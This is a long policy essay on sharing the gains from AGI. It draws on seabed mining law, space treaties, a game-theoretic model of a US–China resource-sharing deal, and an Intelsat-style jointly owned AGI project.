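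Congress had already passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, describing it as an interim measure to "encourage the successful conclusion" of a treaty based on the common heritage principle, as UiT's *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* recounts. The law imposed a tax of about 0.75% of the metals' value, which would have cost the billion-dollar mine $7.5 million a year. The proceeds were to go into a trust fund for international revenue sharing. The tax has since expired, so the fund has no source of income, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Executive Order Prompts Action on Seabed Mining and Foreign Collaboration*.

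### The weaker terms of 1994

Nearly all the countries that ratified the convention during the 1980s were developing ones. They faced running an Authority without most of the states that could finance it or mine the seabed. Metal prices had also been lower than expected and mining seemed far off, so these countries lost little at the time by giving up future income. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The table compares its main terms with the old ones.

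| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 5% rising to 12%, or a smaller royalty plus a share of profits | Rates left for later, within the range for mining on land |
| Technology | Compulsory sale on commercial terms | Purchase on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Output | A ceiling linked to demand for nickel | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise | Members help finance its first mine | Starts through joint ventures, and members need not finance a mine |
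| Amendments | Three quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | This procedure no longer applies |
| Reserved areas | Half of each proposed area | Kept |

The 1994 agreement still lets the Authority's members review the system at any time, as the environmental law database Ecolex notes. But it gave industrial countries enough votes on the Authority's governing Council to block decisions they disliked. It also guaranteed a Council seat to whichever country had the largest economy in 1994, if that country joined. The United States still has not taken that seat, and in July 2026 members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would make way if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

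Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, asked whether the new terms would be a "breakthrough to universality". They nearly were, as Germany, Japan, China, France, Britain and Russia had all joined by the end of 1997, and the Authority now has more than 170 members. President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on it. Developing countries gave up most of what they had won in 1982, largely to satisfy the United States, which still has not joined.

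### American licences outside the treaty

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 but has not finished them.

President Trump's *Executive Order 14285* (April 2025) directed officials to speed up mining permits under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, including for seabed that belongs to no country. It also requested a report on whether an "international benefit-sharing mechanism" would be feasible. The order therefore left sharing possible, but the United States would decide how much to give and to whom.

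The first applicant was The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that already had exploration contracts with the Authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. It applied to the US government through a separate American subsidiary. One of its exploration applications covers about 122,000 square kilometres with an estimated 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules, according to *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. Other companies followed, and by October 2026 the areas they had claimed through the United States were comparable in size to the area the Authority had set aside, according to Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas* (2026).

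In 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency in charge, certified that exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. Conservation groups sued on September 30, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company also wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its first application. It expected a decision on that permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

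Licences alone may not raise much to share. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that in November 2026 a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of seabed in American waters, where the Authority has no claim. The bid works out to about 19 cents an acre.

### How the Authority and its members responded

In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked for information from contractors that might be breaking their contracts, which Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025) called a tentative step. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, wrote to 21 contractors in January 2026. All of them replied that they had nothing to report, and two added that the request was unlawful.

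The Metals Company's two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the convention's tribunal. It was the first contested case the tribunal's seabed chamber had heard, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains. On July 18 the judges ordered the Authority to give the companies more information about its inquiry, but did not decide who was right. Days later the Council extended the exploration contract of the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary. Several governments insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry, but Greenpeace warned that companies would take a lack of consequences as permission.

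The Authority could at least cancel its contracts with these companies. Another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., has no contract with the Authority and no sponsoring state. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore concludes that this leaves the Authority "effectively sidelined".

Members agree that the Authority alone should regulate seabed mining, and 46 countries want a moratorium or pause. But in July 2026 members could not even agree to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the treaty. China and Russia supported a request, while Britain, Australia and others wanted more work on the questions first. Members put the matter off until 2027.

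Many were particularly worried that about 80,000 square kilometres of the American applications overlap with reserved areas, the one important concession to poorer countries that the 1994 agreement had kept. With an approved budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028 combined, the Enterprise is in no position to mine those areas first.

Lawyers disagree about whether mining outside the treaty is illegal. The United States never accepted the treaty, and Eastwood, Chung and Samsonova, in *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*, argue that two articles often cited against the applicants do not ban all such mining. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that duties to prevent environmental damage bind the United States as customary law, whatever the status of the treaty's resource-sharing rules. If that is right, other countries have a better legal case for limiting the harm from American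 mining than for claiming a share of its profits.

They could also make the mining less profitable. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, suggests copying the measures used against illegal fishing, such as closing ports to the ships and markets to the catch. This might work against The Metals Company, which has tested its processing at a smelter in Japan, a member of the Authority. It would not work against a miner that could process and sell everything at home.

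Even if every country obeyed the Authority, there might be little to share. Seabed mining would compete with mines on land, and the Authority is supposed to help developing countries that lose income to it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports a consultants' estimate that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax revenue. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Authority's members that it could not pay such compensation and still have a surplus. AGI could cause the same problem on a larger scale, since a fund might have to support people who lost their jobs before it could give anything to everyone else.

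### Space: a ban on claims and silence about mining

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as their territory, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Countries may otherwise explore and use space freely, but they must do so for the benefit of all countries. The treaty does not define this benefit, require royalties, or settle whether a company that digs up ice on the Moon owns the ice. The United States and the Soviet Union joined while they were racing to the Moon and neither could be sure of winning.

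Diplomats tried to fill the gap with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which declared the Moon and the rest of the solar system beyond Earth the common heritage of mankind. Members promised to negotiate rules for mining, including equitable sharing of the benefits, when it was "about to become feasible". This postponed the hard bargaining until mining was near, when the likely winners would have the least reason to share.

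The L5 Society, an American group that wanted people to settle in space, campaigned against the Moon Agreement. It hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had worked on the seabed negotiations. Opponents feared an Enterprise for the Moon and argued that nobody would invest without knowing the future rules. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed. Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, leaving 17 members, none of which has launched a person on its own rocket.

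Some countries have since taken a different approach and filled the gap with national laws. In 2015 the US Congress gave Americans the right to own and sell whatever they extract in space, while denying that this was a claim to territory. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, state that extraction does not "inherently" amount to claiming territory. More than 60 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not. The accords do not require anyone to share revenue.

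Supporters of these laws compare mining to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The comparison is weaker for resources that do not replenish. A company that removed all the ice from a lunar crater would have everything of value in it without claiming the crater. A country could likewise surround the Sun with solar panels and take nearly all its energy while claiming no territory. Any plan to give people shares of the galaxies would therefore have to limit what others may take from each share, as well as record who owns it.

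### Tordesillas and Antarctica

In 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas. They drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, through land that neither had seen. Spain took the west and Portugal the east, which turned out to include part of Brazil.

The two crowns respected the bargain fairly well. When they disagreed about who owned the spice islands of Asia under it, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats in 1529 to settle the matter. Portuguese settlers later pushed far beyond the line in Brazil, and the crowns agreed on new borders in 1750. The people who already lived in the Americas had no say in the bargain. France, England and the Netherlands had received nothing from it, and they ignored the line once they had the ships to do so.

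The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims without settling them. Seven of its twelve original signatories claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. All seven could keep their claims, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim or create a new one. This removed much of the reason to race for territory. The treaty also allowed any of the main members to call a review conference after 30 years, but none has.

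The Antarctic Treaty did not cover minerals. Its members spent six years negotiating rules for mining, but Australia and France rejected the result in 1989. Two years later the members agreed to ban mining instead. From 2048 any of the main members can ask for a review of the ban. The ban has held so far, but few companies would have wanted to mine there because most of the continent is under kilometres of ice.

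### Which terms lasted, and how AGI differs

Bans on claiming territory have lasted best. They apply equally to everyone, and countries give up little by accepting them while the territory is hard to use. A breach would also be obvious, and rivals could respond with claims of their own. Promises of money and technology did much worse. Industrial countries got the seabed terms cut before anyone had paid any royalties, and the reserved areas are under threat now that mining looks practical.

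The United States never ratified the treaty, so it has not broken a promise to share. No member of the Authority appears to have licensed seabed mining outside the treaty. The seabed case is therefore better evidence that a likely winner will refuse to join an agreement than that it will join and then cheat. Countries agreed on the principle of sharing in 1970 but left the rates for later, which gave the United States twelve years to work out that it would be paying.

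Diplomats also had time to correct their mistakes. Twenty-seven years passed between Pardo's speech and the 1994 agreement, and no commercial mine opened in the meantime. During an intelligence explosion, a badly drafted term might take effect before anyone could renegotiate it.

Seabed nodules also could not give any country a decisive strategic advantage. A United States with cheaper nickel would still need allies and trading partners. There were several strong states throughout this period, so an American claim to the Moon would have prompted a Soviet or Chinese one. After AGI, a country far ahead of its rivals might not need to worry about their claims, and the bans that have lasted best could lose much of their support.

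The method for choosing reserved areas still seems worth copying, because it can produce a fair division even when one side knows far more than the other about what they are dividing. But it only helps if the weaker side can take possession of its half or at least keep others from mining it.

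## A resource-sharing deal between the United States and China

The United States refused the seabed treaty once it was clear that American companies would pay. A deal with China over AGI could avoid that problem if both countries signed it before either knew which would win. In March 2026 Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, estimated what such a deal might be worth to each side. The two countries would agree on fixed shares of future resources, such as energy and territory in space, and the winner would leave the other its share. Forethought considers this the most promising kind of early agreement but also the hardest to bring about.

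Official talks are far more modest, and neither government appears to have proposed dividing the wealth from AGI. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for dealing with incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). When they met in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The US government says both leaders want humans involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

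### What each side would accept

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. The United States wins with probability p, and both governments agree on p.

Forethought assumes that each government cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls. The value, or utility, of r units is therefore log₁₀(r), so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing 0. If the United States has a probability p of winning, racing gives it an average utility of 4p and gives China 4(1 − p).

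A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a party values exactly as much as a given gamble. Setting log₁₀(r) equal to each side's average utility and solving for r gives

United States: 10^(4p)

China: 10^(4(1 − p)).

Each government should accept any guaranteed share larger than its certainty equivalent. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received this minimum:

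S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds, each side's minimum is 10², or 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000, fifty times as much. The table shows what happens as the United States becomes more likely to win.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
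| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

In every row, some deal can benefit both sides, but the United States would insist on at least 91% of everything if its chance of winning were 99%. It would accept an even split only if 4p is no more than log₁₀(5,000), where p is its chance of winning. Since log₁₀(5,000) is about 3.7, p can be no higher than 92.5%. The same limit applies to China's chance, so both sides would accept an even split only when the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the favourite would prefer racing to an even split.

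China's minimum in the lower rows is hard to take literally. At 90%, the model predicts that China would give up three quarters of what it has now, because it would lose even more by losing the race. Real leaders might refuse out of pride, or gamble on a war. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the weaker side might not want to "lose face" by accepting an unequal deal. But the United States could easily offer more, since even a hundred times China's minimum would be only 250 units.

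### The cost of waiting

The odds will change as the race goes on, but neither government can predict in which direction. If both expected the American chance to rise from 80% to 85% by next year, they would already put it at 85%. A shift toward more lopsided odds shrinks the surplus by more than an equal shift toward even odds enlarges it.

For example, suppose the American chance is 80% today and is equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year. The surplus today is 8,409 units. Next year it will be 9,353 if the chance falls to 70% and 6,016 if it rises to 90%, an average of 7,685.

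In symbols, write p′ for next year's estimate and E for an average over what might happen. The lack of any predictable drift means that E[p′] = p, which makes p what mathematicians call a martingale. The surplus is also concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere, because its second derivative is

S″(p) = −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))),

which is always negative. For any concave function, the average of the outcomes is no higher than the outcome at the average, a result called Jensen's inequality. Therefore

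E[S(p′)] ≤ S(p).

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose each government always gets its minimum plus half of what is left after both minimums are met. In the example, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today. If it waited, it would get 5,308 or 6,989, for an average of 6,148. Good news would raise its minimum by far more than bad news would lower it. China would get 4,211 units if the deal were signed today, but an average of only 3,852 if the United States waited.

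China could respond by offering better terms now, such as 6,150 units for the United States and 3,850 for itself. Both countries should prefer this deal to waiting, because both dislike the uncertainty about next year's terms. Forethought concludes that the two sides should always sign as early as possible, provided they can bargain freely.

However, the two governments lose less by waiting than the drop in the surplus suggests. Most of the 724 units that disappear from it are added to what the United States can demand. If both governments were sure to sign next year, they would still have 10,000 units to divide. Allowing for their dislike of risk, they would together lose the equivalent of only about 150 units from the delay. The serious danger is that they never sign, because the race ends first or the leader becomes too confident to want a deal.

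### How much depends on the assumptions

Both governments gain from the deal only because they dislike risk. If they valued every unit equally, racing would be worth 10,000p + (1 − p) units to the United States and 10,000(1 − p) + p to China. These always add up to 10,001, the total the winner and loser would hold, so no deal could make both better off.

In an intermediate case, where value grew with the square root of resources, each government would need at least about 2,550 units to accept a deal at even odds, and an even split would suit both only if the American chance of winning was between about 30% and 70%. A government that mainly wants security and prosperity is probably closer to Forethought's assumption, because it would run out of useful things to buy. A ruler who wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with a favoured way of life would come closer to valuing every unit equally.

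In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler had already argued that a thousandfold increase in resources would make fighting over them look foolish. A 2024 essay of the same title makes the case with the same logarithmic scale. If the combined resources of two equal rivals grew by half, a rival that took 90% of the total would gain more than twice as much utility as one that took 50%. If the total grew a thousandfold, taking 90% would add only about 9% to the gain. The logarithm may even understate how quickly extra wealth loses value. The essay observes that most people living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about having $200 million a year rather than $100 million.

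In the model, a deal is possible even if both governments are quite overconfident. Each has secrets and may exaggerate its progress to get better terms, the bluffing problem that Fearon described. But if each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would need only 1,585 units to accept a deal, leaving 6,830 to divide. Even if each put its own chance at 90%, an even split would satisfy both. No deal is possible once both are more than 92.5% sure of winning. With square-root utility, that limit drops to about 70%, and if they valued every unit equally, any overconfidence would rule out a deal.

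Extreme confidence is still a risk. *AI 2040 Plan A* is a scenario in which the two countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A co-author's reply to a critical review, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, concedes that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up, or if its leaders did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. If China did catch up, the United States would be keener to sign, since the side falling behind usually wants a deal more.

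A deal is harder to reach if leaders care about being ahead rather than about how much they have. If a tie were worth half as much as a victory and nothing else mattered, whichever side had better than even odds of winning would always refuse an even split. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI to repress their citizens and change the balance of power. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding such views with unfounded confidence.

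A government that wants a lead only because it fears attack might accept a deal that made it safe in some other way, but one that wants power over its rival for its own sake would not. Drexler's essay treats this desire for power as a problem that abundance does not solve.

Losing might also be less terrible than the model assumes. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side's minimum at even odds would be 3,000, and both would accept an even split only if the American chance of winning was between 27% and 73%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that defeat would be much less terrible if AI gave nobody a decisive strategic advantage. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, whether the first project to build AGI could decide the world's future depends on how fast, large and concentrated the intelligence explosion is. The deal is worth most when the winner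 would be too strong for anyone to punish for breaking it, but the model assumes that the winner keeps its word.

### When the race itself is dangerous

Forethought's basic model leaves out the possibility that the race ends in disaster for both countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of researchers to put the chance of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence at 15%. Suppose such a catastrophe would leave each country with 1 unit, and that a deal would prevent it. Racing would then be worth 10^(3.4p) units to the United States, where p is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Even if p were 1, racing would be worth only about 2,500 units, so the United States should gladly accept half. A catastrophe risk of about 8% would be enough to make an even split acceptable, whatever its chance of winning.

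A resource-sharing deal works only if the two countries stop racing. They could agree to divide resources and still cut corners on safety, although each would have less reason to. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each country either races or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI is worth −C. If a country would certainly win by racing and certainly lose by pausing, and defeat is worth nothing, it should race unless losing control is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If a treaty guaranteed the loser 0.3 and left the value of winning unchanged, this threshold would fall to about 3.7.

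Sharing could be especially useful when one country is well ahead. Roussel and colleagues identify conditions in which the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A laggard with a guaranteed share would have less to gain from overtaking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that states might race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because coming second would be worse still. It argues that voluntary pauses probably wouldn't help, since they don't change the rewards for winning and losing. A believable promise to share would change those rewards.

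### Signing before anyone is wise enough

Forethought considers haste the main objection to early deals of any kind. Most countries do not let children take on debt or sign long employment contracts, because children may not understand what they are giving up. Officials who divided the galaxies in the next few years might understand even less, because they would have no experience of a world after AGI and little idea what its resources could be used for.

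Some regret is harmless. A homeowner whose house never burns down may regret buying insurance, but the purchase was still sensible. The worry is that the signatories would discover, too late to renegotiate, that their reasoning was bad from the start.

This objection has some force, because the loss from waiting is small in the example above. A government that expected to learn a great deal in the next year might reasonably accept a loss of 150 units out of 10,000. But it could not safely wait through an intelligence explosion, because the odds might move from 80% to near certainty within months.

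As a compromise, Forethought suggests a temporary first deal that might cover only resources that would be useful within, say, 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest later. But if one country had become much stronger by then, it would dictate the new terms. Knowing this, both might start racing again as the deadline approached. A clause that cancelled the deal if a future AI system judged it badly conceived would have a similar weakness, since the two sides would have to agree in advance which system to trust.

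In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the parties fix only the general principles and let wiser successors work out the terms fairly. He suspects that truly wise deals would look very different from any that people have thought of so far. Governments took a similar approach to the seabed in 1970, when they agreed to share and left the amounts for later. Leaving the terms of a US–China deal for later would avoid many early mistakes, but the stronger party would have every reason to interpret the principles in its own favour.

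The two countries could instead guarantee each other a minimum, such as a tenth of the 10,000 units, and leave the rest open. In the worst case, the winner would take the other 9,000. At even odds, each government should still value this deal as highly as 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal. On the logarithmic scale, that is 87% of the benefit of an even split. The favourite should also accept the deal as long as its chance of winning is no higher than 98%, which is well above the point where it would refuse an even split.

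A treaty guaranteeing each country at least a tenth of the resources therefore looks like a better first agreement than one dividing all of them. But a country with a tenth might be unable to defend it against one with nine tenths, so the guarantee would do much less than a full division to keep power from concentrating in one country.

### A guaranteed domain for a dictator

If the deal held, it would give the Chinese Communist Party, or whoever replaced it, a permanent share of space. A single ruler might govern far more people than have ever lived, and no outsider could intervene if the ruler mistreated them.

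The forum essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues that average welfare in such a future would probably be fairly high. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less need to police speech, though the essay acknowledges that secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. Superintelligent planners could also avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward. The essay's main concern is that a party that tolerates little dissent would stop making moral progress and so miss most of the good its share of resources could do.

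Cruelty is a more alarming possibility. In the discussion below the essay, a researcher reports an online survey about whether people who deserve it should suffer unbearable pain forever. After the researchers removed careless answers, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed such punishment. Surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, and opinions expressed online are a poor guide to what a government would do. Still, these figures give little reason to trust either country with unlimited power. Forethought also warns that democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need their citizens' labour or military service, so a dictator might end up controlling the American share too.

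How much a deal would add to the danger depends on what would happen without one. If China had a 50% chance of taking everything, an even split would guarantee it half instead, leaving its average share unchanged. But if the United States had an 80% chance of winning, an even split would raise China's average share from 20% to 50%. Anyone who expected China's share to go badly should object to that. An 80–20 split would keep China's average share at 20%, and both governments should still prefer it to racing, since the United States would need only 1,585 units to accept a deal and China only about 6.

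Any such split would guarantee a dictatorship some territory, whereas a race might leave it with almost nothing. Someone who thinks that even one vast domain of suffering would be intolerable, and that a second would not be much worse, should still prefer the race.

The treaty could also restrict what each side does with its share. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* debated rules against slavery and torture, perhaps with a right for residents to leave. One replied that such rules were badly defined and far from sufficient. Another answered that the obvious alternative was an all-out fight over whose values would prevail, and that agreeing to tolerate each other had ended many religious wars. The rules might not protect people whose rulers used AI to keep them faithful to a creed, because those people might never ask to leave.

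Distance makes any such rule hard to police, since the inhabitants of nearby galaxies might not learn of an atrocity for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending a superintelligent AI with every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. The AI would be stronger than anyone else wherever the craft settled. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, endangering the rest of the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves.

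The proposal would itself be a severe form of lock-in. Its code could be strict enough to prevent moral progress or loose enough to leave loopholes. A fault common to all the nightwatchmen could endanger every settlement at once. The nightwatchmen would also have to watch large factories and computers closely, which is incompatible with some ideas of freedom. The people who proposed it say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. A dictator with no plans for mass cruelty would lose little by accepting, but might still refuse to admit an inspector that could not be bribed or dismissed.

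### Everyone else's share

About four fifths of humanity lives outside the two countries and would have no say in a deal between them, just as people outside Spain and Portugal had no say in the Treaty of Tordesillas. The deal would also not oblige either government to give its own citizens anything.

The two powers could include others while giving up little. At even odds, if they set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 units for the rest of the world, each would still receive 4,000, or forty times its minimum. But they have no selfish reason to do so. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that for every plan to spread power widely, there is a nearly identical plan in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer the second plan. A co-author of the scenario replies that there are degrees of concentration, and that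 several governments sharing control would be much less bad than one global dictator.

A two-power deal seems better than a single winner, but other countries probably should not expect the two powers to include them later out of kindness. They need something to bargain with before AGI arrives. Forethought suggests that democracies other than the United States could expand their role in making advanced chips, which both powers need for now.

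### Not building it, or building it together

Michael Dickens, replying to Forethought and finm, argues that if the two countries trusted each other enough to agree on how to share future resources, they might do better to agree to delay superintelligence. Under his proposal, they would not build it until there was broad agreement that people knew how to make it safe, and would decide what it should do only after that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty for this purpose.

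A pause seems more urgent than a division of galaxies because a race could be so dangerous. But a pause would leave open who controls superintelligence when it ends, and each country would worry that the other was preparing to race ahead. A guaranteed minimum share would make that prospect less frightening, so it could usefully be part of the same treaty. Neither would be easy to get. AI 2040 gives individual estimates of only 3–15% for the chance that its own plan will happen, as Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. It also estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

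Another commenter, OscarD, objects to having two blocs at all. He fears that they would threaten or fight each other, or waste resources in a race to settle space. He would prefer that the United States and China build one superintelligence together and share influence over its decisions, like parties in a parliament. Trades between different moral views should be easier inside a single system than between two armed powers. The joint AI could also enforce the agreement.

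In a more ambitious version, the two countries would agree on a process of moral reflection, train the AI on Western and Chinese texts, and let it act on the conclusions it reaches. Each government might sign because it believed honest reflection would prove it right. Forethought's bargain works even when both sides have the same beliefs, but in this version their disagreement would give each side an extra reason to sign.

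That disagreement could also break the bargain. If the AI began to favour liberal democracy during its training, Chinese officials would have a reason to stop the project or change the curriculum, and American officials would have the same reason if it began to favour one-party rule. Both sides would have to keep to the process after learning which of them was likely to be disappointed. They would also be permanently giving up separate centres of power, so if the training went wrong and neither country noticed, no independent power would be left to correct it.

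## A jointly owned AGI project modelled on Intelsat

Most of the deals described so far depend on a winner handing something over afterwards. Several states could instead build AGI together and own it jointly from the start, so that none of them ever holds it alone. They would not have to rely on a rival's promise to share, but each would have to trust its partners not to seize the project.

The most detailed plan of this kind is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought published the plan in January 2026, and no government appears to have taken it up.

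### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to work with partners because it was losing the space race and wanted a quick success, and because it hoped a shared network would win over developing countries. Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system mainly for calls between America and Europe.

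In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States, and in August 1964 a small group of allies signed interim terms for a global satellite system. Members paid for the satellites and held ownership and votes in proportion to what they had paid. Comsat managed the system for all of them. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, with the rest shared among fifteen smaller members.

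With 61% of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, also needed at least 12.5 percentage points of support from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. To prevent deadlock, the requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 points for some urgent matters, and the United States could then go ahead with just those three allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

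Existing members' shares shrank as others joined, but newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969.

### Why the United States gave up control

The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because the terms were temporary. The 1964 agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms by early 1969. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the network, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional networks.

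The United States could have prevented this, so Intelsat is an example of a dominant founder keeping a promise to give up control. The interim terms stayed in force until members replaced them. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series), the new terms needed approval from two thirds of the member states, together holding at least two thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half the shares, so it could have kept the interim terms by refusing to sign.

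But the United States gave up fairly little by keeping the promise. It already had the quick success and the type of satellite it wanted, which suited developing countries because the ground stations were cheap. It expected its technical lead to shrink anyway, and it still needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Forethought acknowledges that a country with a growing lead in AGI might be less willing to make the same trade.

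The United States also kept the most dangerous technology to itself. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but the agreement excluded rocket launch technology, which was closely related to nuclear missile technology. The US armed forces set up their own satellites. An AGI project could not separate commercial from military technology as easily, because the same system might run a company or plan a war.

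Intelsat's later history suggests that such a body may not reliably help poor countries. It had to charge everyone the same rates, so when competition from other satellites and undersea cables forced down prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Rich members gradually lost interest, especially after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Who would own the AGI

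Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to the chip industry. Other countries could buy in later.

The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would stop training models that need more than a set amount of computation (initially 10²⁷ arithmetic operations) unless the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they respected the limit and did not attack members. They would receive free shares, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that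 members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off everyone else from trade in AI.

The table shows how the shares would divide a profit of $10 trillion a year if the project paid it all out and every country outside the founding group was in good standing.

| Owner | Share | Yearly profit | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $5.2 trillion | $15,300 |
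| Eight other founders | 15% | $1.5 trillion | $3,600 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | $1 trillion | $130 |
| Countries, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% | $2.3 trillion | Depends on who buys |

Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. A country of 5 million people would receive about $610 per person and India about $70. The 10% would grow with the project's profits, unlike the UN's proposed AI fund. But most people would receive less than a hundredth as much as each American.

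### Two votes

Votes would follow shares, so the United States would have 52% of them. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what values and loyalties the AI can have, and deciding when to deploy a model.

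Suppose the United States wants to buy chips for a training run three times as large as the last one, and every other member objects. This is an ordinary decision, so the United States wins by 52 to 48.

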